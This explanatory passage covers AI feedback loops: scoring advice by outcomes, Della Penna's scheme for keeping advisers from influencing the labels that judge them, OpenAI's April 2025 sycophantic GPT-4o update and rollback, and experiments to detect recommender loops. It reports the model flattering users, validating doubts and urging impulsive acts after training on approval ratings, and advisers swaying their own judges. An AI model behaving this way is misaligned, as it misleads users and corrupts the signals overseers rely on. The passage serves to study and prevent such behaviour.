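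The researchers recommend testing the policy instead, by randomly giving the model to some caregivers and withholding it from others, who serve as a holdout group. The test compares how many patients survive in each group, rather than measuring how well the model predicted survival. They also recommend models that predict the effect of treatment. In the example, such a model would predict 70% survival for slow-growing tumours with or without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumours, it would predict 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without, so the hospital would know whom to treat. Building such a model requires data from good trials, or records that contain everything that affected both treatment and survival.

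### Who decides whether the advice was good?

An adviser can also influence the label, meaning the judgement or outcome used as the right answer when its advice is scored. Della Penna (2026) studies this problem for paid advisers in *Beyond Self-Resolution* and proposes letting advice affect the decision but not the label that determines the adviser's own payment.

One example is a marketplace where providers offer to move a company's computer system. Each submits a plan and predicts how well it will work. If the same language model reads the plans, picks a provider and later judges whether the work succeeded, a persuasive plan could win the contract and also make the final judgement more favourable. It would be safer to judge success from hidden tests, logs of the work or a later audit.

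Della Penna measures the remaining influence with ε, which limits how far an adviser's report can change the probability of any set of labels. Honest advice remains the best strategy if

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more an adviser would expect to earn from honest advice than from any alternative if its report could not affect the label. *D* is what it could gain from steering the decision, and *L* is the most its payment can change with the label. If γ is 10, *D* is 3 and *L* is 100, the right-hand side is 9 when ε is 0.03, so the condition holds, but 13 when ε is 0.05, so it fails. Doubling all payments in the second case doubles γ and *L*, so γ and 2*L*ε both become 20 and the condition still fails. Higher pay can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but it cannot offset the adviser's influence over the judge, because 2*L*ε grows in proportion to γ.

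Asking a language model for the judgement in a separate step isn't enough. Della Penna cites evidence that language models prefer text they recognise as their own. He proposes switching at random, without warning, to a label that the adviser can't affect. Doing this half the time halves ε.

The rule wouldn't have saved the patients in the radiotherapy example. The model didn't write the survival records, but its predictions determined who got treatment, and treatment affected survival. Della Penna treats cases where an adviser changes the outcome by influencing the decision as a separate problem, which his rule doesn't solve. The rule applies more directly to chat assistants trained on users' ratings, because a flattering reply can raise its own rating.

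### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

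The tests OpenAI relied on gave little sign of the problem:

| Test before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including most tests of behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

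OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks didn't yet include that work. The model's test results were good, but experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had trained on. If training made the model better at winning approval, its ratings would likely rise whether or not its advice improved. The experts' impressions were less precise, but they didn't depend on how much users enjoyed being agreed with.

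After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

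It promised to add tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers, and to block a release over problems with behaviour even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret flattering advice, but the assistant can influence long-term ratings too, because someone who has grown to rely on it may remain satisfied with it.

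The episode shows that user ratings can push a model in a harmful direction and that ordinary tests can miss the change. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and doesn't report using ratings of the sycophantic version to train another model, so the episode doesn't show a loop strengthening over repeated rounds of training.

### Detecting the loop itself

A holdout group can show the combined effect of a system's advice and any loop. To find out how much the loop contributes, an experiment has to vary the return path separately from the advice. Suppose a platform forms four groups of viewers. It gives two of them an extra push of one recommendation, and it lets the recommender respond to viewers' behaviour in one pushed group and one unpushed group. In the linear loop with a gain of 0.4, the results would be:

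| | Recommender doesn't respond to these viewers | Recommender responds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra clicks caused by the push | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The gain is 1 − 0.50/0.83, or 0.4. If the two effects were equal, there would be no sign of a loop during the test. Measuring the difference between two effects takes many more people than measuring one effect. Here, an experiment just large enough to detect the 0.50 effect would need about nine times as many people to detect the 0.33 difference as reliably, even if clicks were no more variable with the return path open.

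To keep viewers' behavior from influencing the recommender, the platform has to freeze the model and withhold viewers' latest clicks from its inputs. But a frozen model becomes outdated when a new series comes out or tastes shift, and the platform could mistake this for the effect of the loop. It could avoid this by continuing to train the unresponsive recommender on data from people outside the experiment. Each group with a responsive recommender needs its own training data, since otherwise the groups would affect one another through the shared model.

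The platform should also test pushes in both directions and of different sizes, because a loop that amplifies a small push may level off after a large one, and people who get hooked when shown more chair clips may not lose interest when shown fewer. The platform should continue the test through several rounds of retraining and record how the effect grows from one round to the next. If the effect is still growing when the test ends, the measured effect is only a lower limit on the full effect.

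A test should measure more than clicks and ratings, because the advice affects them directly. A navigation service could measure journey times for all drivers in a town, including those who don't use it. For a chat assistant, researchers could ask people some weeks later what they did on its advice and whether they regret it, and check their factual beliefs against independent sources.

Briefly withholding advice at random can also help distinguish a new taste from reliance on the feed. A service could stop showing chair clips to a few randomly chosen viewers for a day and see how many search for the clips.
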